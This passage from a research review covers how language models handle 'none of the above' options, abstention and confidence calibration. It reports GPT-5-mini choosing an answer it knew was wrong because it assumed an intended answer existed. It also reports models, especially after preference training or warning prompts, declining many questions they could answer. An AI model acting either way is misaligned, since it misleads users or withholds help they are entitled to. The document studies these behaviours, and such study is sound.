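Quadrupling the penalty moved no model's rate by more than 1.5 points. Telling models that there might be no right option, instead of giving them only the scoring rule, lowered the rate by 8 to 30 points. The items and the models' knowledge stayed the same, so this drop is strong evidence that scores fall partly because the questions imply that one option is right. The penalty result is weaker evidence that penalties don't matter, because even a 2-point penalty makes answering worthwhile at a one-in-three chance of being right. Kim and Jung tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 only with the 1-point penalty and the "none correct" instruction, so it isn't clear how much changing the penalty or the instruction would affect them.

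Every model still made some wrong choices under the clearest instruction, and two of GPT-5-mini's replies suggest why. One item asks for the sum of an infinite series, which the model correctly calculated as about 1.58198. When Kim and Jung removed the correct option, 1.581, the model did the same calculation and chose 1.618 as the closest option. The other item asks how many points a network needs before it must contain either three points all linked to one another or two points with no link between them. After the correct answer, 3, was removed, the model found 3 again, noted that it wasn't listed, and recalled that a related problem has the answer 6. It then wrote, "Given the provided choices, the intended answer must be 6."

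In both cases the model identified the right answer and recognized that it was missing from the options, so neither a lack of knowledge nor a failure to detect the missing answer can explain the choice. The model seems to have treated the item as having an intended answer and looked for the closest match. Two examples can't show how common this is, but they show that the least-wrong and implied-answer explanations can both apply to the same choice.

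### Do models expect NOTA to be wrong?

Test-writers often include NOTA as a wrong answer. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learned this from their training text, which would explain why several score below chance when NOTA is correct, but they don't report how often NOTA is correct in such text. The least-wrong explanation would also account for below-chance scores, because a model that always picked the most plausible specific answer would never choose NOTA and would score zero on these questions.

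Examples in the prompt are a better test because they can change what a model expects without changing the item. In the 2024 experiments on the least-wrong explanation, examples whose correct answer was NOTA raised GPT-3.5's score on altered MMLU items from 24% to 49%, and GPT-4o's from 60% to 69%. A bias against choosing NOTA evidently explains part of the drop in these two models' scores. However, Llama 2 13B's score fell from 17% to 7% with the examples.

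Tam and colleagues compared two wordings of the option, and scores were lower with "Answer not found" than with "None of the above". They fell from 32% to 13% for a Llama 8B model, from 32% to 22% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 48% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini. These drops suggest that models haven't only learned to avoid the familiar phrase, because a less familiar one should then have raised scores. "Answer not found" may have lowered them because it sounds more like an error message than an answer.

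Examples in which NOTA is always correct might teach a model to recognise missing answers, or just to choose NOTA more often. A higher score on a test where NOTA is always right doesn't show which of these the model learned.

### A threshold for choosing NOTA

Suppose that a language model gives each listed answer some amount of support, and chooses NOTA when the support for the strongest one, $M$, is below a threshold, $\tau$. This support is usually higher when the right answer is listed, but $M$ can still be low if the model barely knows that answer. $M$ can also be high when the right answer is missing, because a wrong answer is tempting.

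Let $H$ be the share of NOTA-keyed items on which it chooses NOTA, and $F$ the share of NOTA-distractor items on which it does so. Raising $\tau$ increases both. If $M$ follows bell curves of equal width in the two cases, the distance between their centres is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so $z(50\%) = 0$ and $z(84\%)$ is about 1. This distance is the model's *sensitivity*. It measures how well the model tells a missing answer from a present one, and it stays the same when only the threshold moves.

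Take two hypothetical models that never choose a wrong specific answer when the right one is listed:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses NOTA when NOTA is correct ($H$) | 60% | 85% |
| Chooses NOTA when another option is correct ($F$) | 5% | 30% |
| Average accuracy over equal numbers of both | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Sensitivity | 0.253 + 1.645 = 1.90 | 1.036 + 0.524 = 1.56 |

The averages are equal, but X is better at telling the two kinds of item apart. It is just less inclined to choose NOTA. If X's threshold were adjusted so that it chose NOTA on 85% of the NOTA-keyed items, as Y does, it would wrongly choose NOTA on 19% of the others, compared with Y's 30%. With the best threshold for each, X would average 83% and Y 78%.

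Changing the proportion of items where NOTA is correct can reverse the ranking. If NOTA is correct on a quarter of the items, X scores 86% and Y 74%. If it is correct on three quarters, X scores 69% and Y 81%. When it is correct on every item, the score is $H$, and a model can score 100%, whatever its sensitivity, by raising its threshold until it always chooses NOTA.

This weakness affects some of the evidence above, because Kim and Jung allowed abstention only when they had deleted the right answer. GPT-5 rejected the wrong options on about 90% of the items it had solved, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would also have abstained under the same instruction when the right answer was present. Claude Sonnet 5's higher error rate could likewise reflect a stronger tendency to answer rather than a weaker ability to detect missing answers.

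Eltahir and colleagues report both kinds of error on QuALITY. With a printed "none" option, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than Gemma 3 27B when the right answer was missing (62.0% against 44.7%), but it also chose "none" more often when the right answer was there (26.8% against 8.7%). The formula gives sensitivities of 0.92 for Qwen and 1.23 for Gemma, so Gemma was better at detecting missing answers despite its lower score on them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, with rates of 89.7% and 18.0%, had a sensitivity of 2.18.

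In these terms, plausible distractors raise $M$ on NOTA-keyed items, which makes it harder to detect that the answer is missing. Instructions and learned expectations mostly move the threshold. A memorised answer raises $M$ when that answer is listed, which can lift a model's ordinary score, but memorisation doesn't explain why a model would choose Ag when Au is missing. Faulty items are a problem with the test itself, because they are keyed NOTA even though an acceptable answer is listed.

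The threshold has to apply to how good an answer is in itself, not just to how it compares with the others. In Munot's decision models, for example, the probabilities always add up to 100%, so at least one choice on a short list has to get a large share, even if they are all wrong. When no listed choice was correct and there was no NOTA option, two of the models gave their top choice an average probability of 49% to 87%, depending on the model and the task.

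### Training a model to choose NOTA

Tam and colleagues tried to fix the problem with further training, and their results show why a test needs both kinds of NOTA item. They made three versions of each MMLU training question: an ordinary one, one with NOTA as the correct answer and one with NOTA as a wrong option. Llama 3 8B answered each version eight times, and the researchers trained it on these answers after discarding questions it always got right or always got wrong. One method trained the model to imitate correct answers. The other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), used pairs of right and wrong answers to train it to prefer the right ones. The comparison model was trained only on questions without NOTA.

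| Test | Trained without NOTA | Imitation | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ordinary items | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| MMLU, NOTA-keyed | 28.5% | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| MMLU, NOTA-distractor | 64.1% | 55.0% | 54.7% |
| GPQA, ordinary items | 31.3% | 32.3% | 29.8% |
| GPQA, NOTA-keyed | 18.2% | 24.2% | 38.9% |
| GPQA, NOTA-distractor | 39.0% | 34.9% | 30.0% |

(The paper's text gives 52.3% for imitation on NOTA-keyed MMLU items, but in its table that is the average of the two NOTA forms.)

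On MMLU, DPO doubled the score on NOTA-keyed items and barely changed the score on ordinary ones, so the model hadn't learned much more about the subjects. This supports the idea that reluctance to choose NOTA had lowered its score. Before the researchers discarded any training questions, NOTA was correct in half of those where it appeared, which would have taught the model to expect it more often. The change carried over to GPQA, whose science questions were not part of the training.

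But scores on NOTA-distractor items fell by 9.4 points on MMLU and 9.0 on GPQA. Tam and colleagues call the training an improvement, and the average over the two NOTA forms rose on MMLU from 46.3% to 56.2%. That rise doesn't show that the model became better at detecting missing answers, because the comparison model's threshold was so far from the best one that moving it would have raised the average even without better detection.

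The paper reports accuracy on the NOTA-distractor items but not how often the models wrongly chose NOTA, so we can't calculate their sensitivity. If the comparison model wrongly chose NOTA on, say, 5% of those MMLU items, a higher threshold alone could raise that rate to 19% and raise the model's score on NOTA-keyed items from 28.5% to 57.7%. The extra NOTA choices, on 14% of the NOTA-distractor items, would replace some right answers and some wrong ones, so a 9.4-point fall in accuracy would be unsurprising. DPO may have taught the model to recognise when the right answer is missing, but it could have produced these scores just by making the model choose NOTA more often.

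## Does "none of the above" make a model's confidence more accurate?

A NOTA option can make a model's confidence more accurate, because an ordinary list gives the model no way to indicate that every answer looks poor. Researchers often calculate confidence from the probabilities of the listed options, rescaled to add up to 100%. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), for example, uses the largest rescaled value as its basic measure of confidence.

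### What rescaling throws away

Suppose a model estimates that the four options of an item have chances of 0.20, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 of being right. These add up to only 0.30, so rescaling them to add up to 1 raises the first option from 0.20 to 0.20/0.30 = 0.67. A NOTA option can account for the missing 0.70, but only if the model assigns that probability to it. The last column shows the result if the model gives NOTA only 0.02.

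| Option | Support | Rescaled, no NOTA | NOTA gets 0.70 | NOTA gets 0.02, then rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Third | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| NOTA | – | – | 0.70 | 0.06 |

The 0.67 is the chance that the first option is right, given that one of the four is. An ordinary benchmark guarantees that one of them is, so 0.67 can be perfectly calibrated there, and 0.20 would be far too low. When the right answer may be missing, 0.20 is the better estimate. On a test where NOTA is never the correct answer, any probability assigned to it is misplaced, and including the option could improve calibration only if it happened to reduce the model's existing overconfidence.

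Rescaling can also hide how much evidence a model has. A language model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each possible next token, and a formula called softmax converts these scores to probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the result. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* that logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 30 and 28. They argue that larger logits reflect more evidence from training, and that probabilities alone don't distinguish "I do not know" from "I know more than one answer". When asked to name a president, Meta's LLaMA-2 gave its most likely answer a probability of only 0.377, because many other names were also right.

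### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration with one number, researchers often use the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\right|$$

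Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. For 100 hypothetical answers:

| Answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 40 (80%) | 10 points | 5 points |
| 30 | 60% | 18 (60%) | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 40% | 10 (50%) | 10 points | 2 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 7 points. Average confidence (71%) exceeds accuracy (68%) by only 3 points because underconfidence in the low-confidence group partly offsets overconfidence elsewhere.

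On 100 items like the one with supports of 0.20, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, a model whose supports are accurate would choose the first option with 67% confidence if NOTA were not offered. It would be right on 20 items, so its ECE would be 47 points. If NOTA were offered and the model judged its probability correctly, it would choose NOTA with 70% confidence and be right on 70 items, so its ECE would be zero.

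A low expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary items is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence will be accurate on lists with no right answer. Munot gave three decision models lists of ten human-rights articles and asked which had been violated. When exactly one article had been violated, the models' ECE was 1 to 3 points. When none had been violated and the list had no "none of the above" option, their average confidence in the article they chose was 83% to 87%. Every choice was wrong, so the ECE on those lists was also 83 to 87 points.

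The grouping method can also affect the ECE. When Munot turned the options into separate yes/no questions, the ECE was 3 to 9 points. But about half or more of the answers fell in the lowest confidence group, where nearly all the options were plainly wrong. Without that group, the ECE was 8 to 18 points.

ECE also doesn't show whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to trust. A common measure of that separation is *Calibration-AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% means that confidence is useless for telling them apart, and 100% means that it separates them perfectly. Despite its name, Calibration-AUC doesn't measure calibration, because halving every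 confidence value would leave it unchanged. (The Brier score, discussed with the other scoring rules, reflects both properties.)

### Three kinds of confidence

A model's "confidence" can mean at least three things. Suppose a model is asked for the chemical symbol for gold and chooses Ag when the only options are Ag, Fe and Cu.

- *Token probability* is the probability of the letter next to Ag. *I-CALM* (2026) uses this measure for multiple-choice questions. It compares the letters, so it can be high just because Fe and Cu look worse.
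- *Stated confidence* is a number that the model writes when asked. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) elicits it with the request "Provide the probability that your guess is correct."
- *P(True)* comes from a separate question about whether "Ag" is a correct answer. It is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

P(True) also involves rescaling, but the rescaling does less harm there because a proposed answer is either correct or incorrect. If Ag is wrong, the model can assign probability to "False". In this respect, asking about one answer has the same effect as adding NOTA to a list.

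P(True) still depends on the wording of the question. In one of Munot's examples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions judged whether passages helped show which of two tennis players was older. It gave a passage with one player's birth date a probability of 0.00 when asked whether it "supports the answer", and 0.87 when asked whether it was "needed". But it also gave an irrelevant passage 0.80 under the "needed" wording, so the higher number was hardly better evidence of a passage's relevance.

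### When the model has to judge NOTA

In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The researchers then replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above" (NOTA), so NOTA was correct whenever the replaced option had been the right answer. Accuracy fell sharply and calibration became much worse. Even the largest model chose NOTA too rarely, and putting 20 example questions in the prompt didn't help.

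The same paper suggests that the models had trouble with the NOTA option rather than with judging answers. When the researchers showed the largest model one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true, its probabilities were well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. The result is mainly of historical interest, because the models were trained only to predict text and the researchers didn't screen the items for other acceptable answers. But it does show that a model can be well calibrated about single answers and still be badly calibrated about NOTA.

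Tam and colleagues found that the confidence of a later model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, also gave little warning of errors. When NOTA replaced the right answer, the model got only about 48% of items right, yet the token probability of the letter it chose fell by an average of only 0.03. The change ranged from a fall of 0.06 in international law to a rise of 0.01 in college mathematics. However, the model reasoned step by step before giving a letter, so the letter's probability may mostly reflect the conclusion it had already reached.

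### NOTA as a warning signal

A model that rarely chooses NOTA may still give it more probability when the other answers are bad. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses this to decide which free-text answers to trust. The model writes four answers to a question, and a program lists them as options along with NOTA. The most probable of the four is always taken as the model's answer, even if NOTA is more probable. A higher NOTA probability only lowers the confidence assigned to that answer.

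Calibration-AUC avoids the bias that Kadavath and colleagues found. Suppose a model gives NOTA a probability of 2% when one of the four answers is right and 10% when all are wrong. The model would never choose NOTA, and 10% is far too low when NOTA is certainly correct. But NOTA's probability still separates the two kinds of question perfectly, so Calibration-AUC is 100%. In the terms of the threshold model, Calibration-AUC depends only on sensitivity, so a poor threshold doesn't lower it.

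Ren, Zhao and colleagues tested the method with Google's PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Using the NOTA warning instead of the chosen letter's own score raised Calibration-AUC from 53.2% to 72.6%, while accuracy stayed at about 58%. But asking a separate yes/no question about the chosen answer, without NOTA, did slightly better at 73.8%, and subtracting the NOTA probability from that judgement raised Calibration-AUC to 75.3%.

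*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) repeated the test with five newer models and three sets of questions. In one example, GPT-4.1 was asked which US state produces the most peaches, and it wrote three answers naming California and one naming Georgia. It chose a California answer and gave "none of the above" a probability of about 0.001. In the yes/no judgement, it gave the chosen answer a 0.99 probability of being correct and the Georgia answer 0.42. The combined score for the chosen answer is 0.99 − 0.001 = 0.989.

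The paper highlights results for GPT-4.1 and the small Ministral-3-3B, where NOTA raised Calibration-AUC in 11 of 12 comparisons. Across all five models, it rose in 26 of 30, but the size of the gain depended on the baseline. Replacing the chosen letter's score with the NOTA warning raised Calibration-AUC by an average of 7.1 points, while combining the warning with a yes/no judgement added only 1.9 points over the judgement alone. The letter's score was a weak baseline, with a Calibration-AUC often barely above 50%, partly because several correct options can split the probability between them. Used alone, the yes/no judgement beat the NOTA warning in 13 of 15 cases.

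NOTA is therefore useful as an additional signal of confidence, but asking the model directly about its chosen answer is usually more informative. NOTA made the ranking worse in four of the 30 comparisons. The biggest drop was for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on TruthfulQA, from 66.0% to 60.6%. The prompt also included the advice that an honest "I don't know" is better than a wrong answer, so a high NOTA probability could reflect a lack of knowledge as well as a rejection of the four answers.

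A model may behave as if it had an option that isn't on the list. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested Jev, one of the decision models that Munot studied, on true/false questions whose exact probabilities were known. Jev's answers were consistent with it suppressing a third value, "I don't know". Estimating and accounting for that value raised the median of the paper's "soft accuracy" score from 0.771 to 0.978. Porcedda inferred this value from Jev's answers, and it concerns missing knowledge rather than a missing option.

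### Sets of answers with a guarantee

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a planning method that uses a similar option to decide when a robot should ask for help. For example, if someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, a language model proposes up to four actions. The program then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", which serves as NOTA.

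KnowNo doesn't treat the model's probabilities as accurate. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns them into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one. With 400 test scenarios and a target of 85%, the basic procedure is:

1. For each scenario, record the probability that the model gave to the right option, including "not listed" where that was right.
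2. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 341st as the cut-off (0.85 × 401, rounded up). Suppose it is 0.18.
3. In a new scenario, keep every option with a probability of at least 0.18.
4. If one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The guarantee comes from counting. If the new scenario is drawn in the same way as the 400 old ones, the probability of its right option is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It therefore reaches the cut-off at least 341 times in 401, or 85% of the time. (KnowNo makes the cut-off slightly stricter, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the sets of scenarios it might have started from.)

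In the earlier example, the first option's 0.20 and NOTA's 0.70 would both pass the cut-off, so the robot would ask for help, and the person could supply an action that wasn't on the list. Without NOTA, rescaling would give the first option a probability of 0.67 and the second 0.17. Only the first would pass the same cut-off, so the robot would act on an option with a 20% chance of being right.

Bad probabilities don't break KnowNo's guarantee, but they make it ask for help more often. In kitchen tasks with an 85% target, KnowNo planned correctly 87% of the time with both PaLM-2 and GPT-3.5. It asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2 and 86% with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the fourth option and "not listed", and against the first two.

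The guarantee is an average over all scenarios, so it may not hold for NOTA cases, where the right action is missing from the list. If these make up 10% of scenarios, the set could leave out "not listed" in all of them and still meet an 85% target, as long as it included the right option in at least 94.4% of the others. A designer who cares about missing answers has to check coverage on those cases separately.

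The questions used to set the cut-off also matter. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, measured uncertainty by the size of the set of answers kept after applying the cut-off. They added both "I don't know" and "None of the above" to every item in five tasks, but the right answer was always one of the original options. Their coverage rates, mostly at or above the 90% target, therefore don't measure coverage on questions where "None of the above" is correct. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023) also stresses that the coverage guarantee requires the questions used to set the cut-off and the new questions to come from the same distribution.

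Later work has tried to make these sets smaller and usable with more models. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner to produce smaller sets, and reports that the planner asks for help significantly less often than the baselines. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) estimates uncertainty from how often repeated answers agree, which works for models whose token probabilities aren't available. Long tasks remain difficult because each action changes the robot's next situation. KnowNo handles this by calibrating on whole sequences of steps, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the assumption behind conformal prediction is less plausible in such settings.

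### Training can inflate confidence

A model's confidence also depends on how it was trained. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared four small open models before and after training on human or synthetic preferences between answers. On 500 ordinary multiple-choice items, this training raised overconfidence (the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy) by 0.093, while accuracy barely changed. Overconfidence rose in all four models, but they shared much of their preference data, so they aren't four independent tests.

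Most of this was a general sharpening of the probabilities, which *temperature scaling* can undo. This method divides all the logits by the same number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. Dividing by 2.5, for example, turns probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 into 0.71 and 0.29. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of a model trained on human feedback. In Moon's experiment, calibration error was about the same before and after preference training once a temperature had been fitted to each model.

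Temperature scaling can't replace a "none of the above" (NOTA) option, however. It spreads probability more evenly over the listed options, but their probabilities still add up to 100%, even when all of them are wrong. A temperature that calibrates a model on ordinary items will leave it overconfident when the correct answer is missing.

### When the option earns its place

Testers can check a model's confidence in "none of the above" (NOTA) by comparing the average probability the model gives it with how often it is correct. If NOTA is correct on 25% of items but gets an average probability of 5%, the model gives the other options a combined 95% on average, even though one of them is correct only 75% of the time. With labelled examples, testers can correct this bias by raising NOTA's score on every item, as long as NOTA is correct about as often in later tests.

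No such adjustment can help if NOTA's probability is much the same whether or not the answer is listed. Munot's results show that this depends heavily on the material. On HotpotQA lists with no right passage, the models were 61% to 67% confident in a wrong choice without NOTA, but they usually chose NOTA instead when it was available. On the human-rights lists they seldom chose it, so most of the false confidence remained. NOTA improves a confidence estimate when answers can be missing and the model can tell when they are. Otherwise it only adds another option the model can misjudge, and a separate question about the chosen answer is usually the better check.

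## What happens when a model may decline to answer?

When a test lets a model decline to answer, each item has more possible outcomes than right or wrong. The first table shows the outcomes for two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and the small Mistral 7B, on the 1,000 MMLU items in Abstain-QA. For half of these items, the correct option is "I Don't Know/None of the above". The counts are calculated from percentages that Madhusudhan and colleagues report.

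| Model and type of item | Answered rightly | Answered wrongly | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, answer listed | 385 | 103 | 12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, answer missing | – | 370 | 130 |
| Mistral 7B, answer listed | 233 | 221 | 46 |
| Mistral 7B, answer missing | – | 407 | 93 |

All the usual measures come from these counts:

| Measure | Calculation | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
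| Abstention rate | Declined ÷ all items | 14.2% | 13.9% |
| Coverage | Answered ÷ all items | 85.8% | 86.1% |
| Selective accuracy | Right ÷ answered | 45% | 27% |
| Wrong-answer rate | Wrong ÷ all items | 47.3% | 62.8% |
| Justified abstention | Declined ÷ items with no answer | 26.0% | 18.6% |
| Needless abstention | Declined ÷ items with an answer | 2.4% | 9.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo abstained 142 times and Mistral 7B 139 times, so the abstention rate barely distinguishes them. But 130 of GPT-4 Turbo's abstentions were on items with no right answer, compared with 93 of Mistral 7B's. In the threshold model from earlier, GPT-4 Turbo's sensitivity is 1.33 and Mistral 7B's is 0.44. Selective accuracy can also mislead, because it depends on how many unanswerable items the test contains. On this test, a model that answered every answerable item correctly and never declined would score only 50%.

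Madhusudhan and colleagues also added an instruction not to answer when uncertain, which mentioned the harm a wrong answer could do. Justified abstention rose to 38.6% for GPT-4 Turbo and 71.4% for Mistral 7B, so the weaker model now looks much better on that measure alone. However, Mistral 7B also declined 57.0% of the items that had an answer, compared with GPT-4 Turbo's 3.2%. Its 239 extra abstentions on those items replaced 100 right answers and 139 wrong ones. Withholding 239 answers at random would have removed about 123 right ones, so the instruction mostly made the model decline more often, largely regardless of whether it would have answered correctly.

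### When is an abstention needless?

If a model doesn't know the symbol for gold and replies "I don't know", its reply is true. In the outcome table, this abstention still counts as needless, just as it would if the model had known the symbol. To separate the two cases, a tester has to ask the same question without the option to decline. Ling and colleagues did this by removing the "Unknown" option from their true/false logic problems, and found that models could solve some of the items they had skipped.

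*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a similar design. Models answered 1,000 four-option questions, then answered them again with the option to abstain, so the researchers could compare each abstention with the model's earlier confidence. They also adjusted for question difficulty, because a model that had only learned to avoid hard-looking questions might otherwise seem to be relying on its confidence. They estimated difficulty from repeated runs of GPT-4o.

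In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) gave small models science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, with and without an extra option, "Cannot be determined", that was never correct. Dividing a model's drop in accuracy by the rate at which it chose the option gives a rough estimate of the share of those choices that replaced a right answer, as long as the option didn't change the model's other answers.

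| Model | Chose "Cannot be determined" | Accuracy lost | Right answers lost per 100 abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M, as released | 93.4% | 23 points | 25 |
| OLMo-2-1B, as released | 58.8% | 17 points | 29 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, after preference training | 86.5% | 49 points | 57 |

Blind guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so by declining, the two released models lost few correct answers beyond those they would have guessed by luck. "I don't know" would have been true of most of the items they declined, although "Cannot be determined" was false every time. The preference-trained model, by contrast, declined items it could have answered correctly without guessing.

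Rath also tried to teach SmolLM2-1.7B when to decline. The training examples came from BBQ, a social bias benchmark with questions such as which of two people did something, where the text may give no basis for choosing. The correct reply in these examples was the letter of the "unknown" option. When the examples made up 1% to 7% of the training data, the resulting models chose "Cannot be determined" on 63% to 95% of the questions in ARC-Easy, an easier science set, compared with 14% for the original model. Without that option, they scored 68% to 77%, compared with 76% for the original. The trained models could still answer the science questions, but they had learned to choose an abstention option wherever one appeared. Their scores nonetheless improved on every bias measure that didn't check whether the model had committed to an answer.

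Abstentions can also change from one run to the next. When Rath reran the original models with different random seeds, two of them changed under 1% of their abstentions on ambiguous BBQ items to stereotyped answers, but OLMo-2-1B changed 27%. A researcher who compares a model's abstentions before and after training needs a baseline like this to separate the effect of training from random variation.

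### Different kinds of not-knowing

Abstain-QA mainly tests whether a model detects that the right answer isn't listed, and the results depend heavily on the subject. When the choices included an option to abstain but the prompt gave no further instruction, GPT-4 Turbo declined 83.6% of the unanswerable items in PopQA, which asks simple facts about named people and works. It declined 32.8% of those about Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India, and 26.0% of those from MMLU. Knowledge alone doesn't explain this order, because the model got 77% of the answerable MMLU items right and only 48% of the music ones. PopQA answers are names, and a model that can recall a name can easily detect that it is missing from the choices.

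LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of biology research questions from the non-profit FutureHouse, tests whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know the answer. Each question includes the option "Insufficient information to answer the question" alongside a correct answer, so choosing that option shows only that the model couldn't find or work out the answer. The benchmark reports accuracy over all questions, selective accuracy (called "precision" in the paper) and coverage.

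MetaMedQA, a set of medical exam questions, includes some whose correct answer is missing from the options and others whose answer can't be known. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) used it in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* to test models that do well on medical exams. The models showed significant gaps in recognising the limits of their knowledge and had difficulty telling when a problem lacked the information needed to solve it. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reanalyses 1,373 MetaMedQA items with two OpenAI models, the small GPT-4.1-nano and the newer GPT-5.5, and argues that noticing a missing answer and noticing an unknowable one may be separate abilities. If so, Abstain-QA's combined option could hide the difference.

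MM-UPD applies the same idea to questions about images, pairing each solvable item with an unsolvable version. Suppose a photo shows a red bus and the question is "What colour is the bus?" A tester could delete "red" from the options, replace all the colours with city names, or swap the photo for one of a bowl of fruit. Testers can detect a model that declines everything because it will fail the solvable versions.

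The three kinds of unsolvable item seem to pose different problems for a model. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-1.6, an open model that reads images. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that were stronger when it correctly chose "Unanswerable" than when it correctly answered. Then they amplified those patterns and suppressed the ones that went with answering. This helped most when the image or the options didn't fit the question. When only the right answer was missing, the method had less of an advantage over withholding low-confidence answers. The examples used to find the patterns included items with the answer deleted, so a lack of such examples doesn't explain the weaker result.

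*AbstentionBench* has the widest range, with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out a necessary fact or don't make clear what the user wants. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with no mention of the dog's weight. The models reply in their own words, and in most of the tests they aren't told that they may decline.

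The main score in *AbstentionBench* is recall, the same measure as justified abstention in the table above. Recall was almost perfect on a set of questions about things nobody knows, and close to zero on MediQ, a medical set. Model size made almost no difference. Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged about the same at 8 billion parameters as at 405 billion.

### Printed option, permission or no mention

How a test offers the option to decline can change the results even when the questions stay the same. In *AbstentionBench*, a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that described when to abstain raised recall, the share of questions warranting abstention on which the model abstained. Precision, the share of abstentions that were justified, did not fall much. The default scores therefore understate how well models can recognise unanswerable questions when told to look for them.

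In *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed the right answer from common-sense questions without adding a "none of the above" option. When the instructions explained the possible kinds of answer, including that no option might be right, GPT-4o identified 28.7% of these questions as having no right option and Gemini 2.0 Flash identified 18.2%. The rates fell to 4.7% and 4.0% when the instructions named the kinds of answer without explaining them.

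In the same study, one example in the prompt was enough to reverse the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on logic questions with the answers true, false and unknown:

| Answer in the example | Right on true/false items | Right on "unknown" items | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 99.4% | 0.6% | 50.0% |
| Unknown | 1.6% | 99.4% | 50.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, although the model went from almost never declining to almost always declining. (The 99.4% on true/false items probably doesn't reflect skill at logic, since the model got only 21% of such items right without an example. It may have copied the example's answer, but that would work only if nearly all the items shared it.)

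Eltahir and colleagues found that telling a model in the instructions that it may decline usually has less effect than listing that choice among the answer options. Stronger wording doesn't always make models decline more often. Madhusudhan and colleagues tested an ordinary warning and a more severe one that put emotional pressure on the model. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo declined 9.2% of the unanswerable items under the ordinary warning and 1.6% under the severe one, slightly fewer than with no warning.

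Rath cites a 2026 study by Matheson and colleagues in which large models filled in fields of a clinical registry from patients' records. Although the models were told to answer when confident and decline when not, they declined only about 1% of several thousand fields, and seldom the ones on which they were least accurate.

A test that lists an option to decline is good evidence of how a model will behave in software that also offers one, such as a form with a "not stated" box. It is weaker evidence of how a chatbot will behave, because people who ask a question with a false premise don't usually add that the premise may be false.

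### Does reasoning help a model decline?

Reasoning could help, since a model that works through a problem may find that the answer isn't listed or that a necessary number is missing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4 Turbo a little on Abstain-QA's MMLU items. When the prompt gave no warning, its justified abstention rose from 26.0% to 39.4% and its needless abstention from 2.4% to 4.0%, so its sensitivity rose from 1.33 to 1.48.

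Training models to reason had the opposite effect in *AbstentionBench*, lowering recall by an average of 24%. The paper compared two reasoning models from early 2025 with the ordinary models they were built on. The reasoning models were a version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1, which is based on Qwen2.5-32B.

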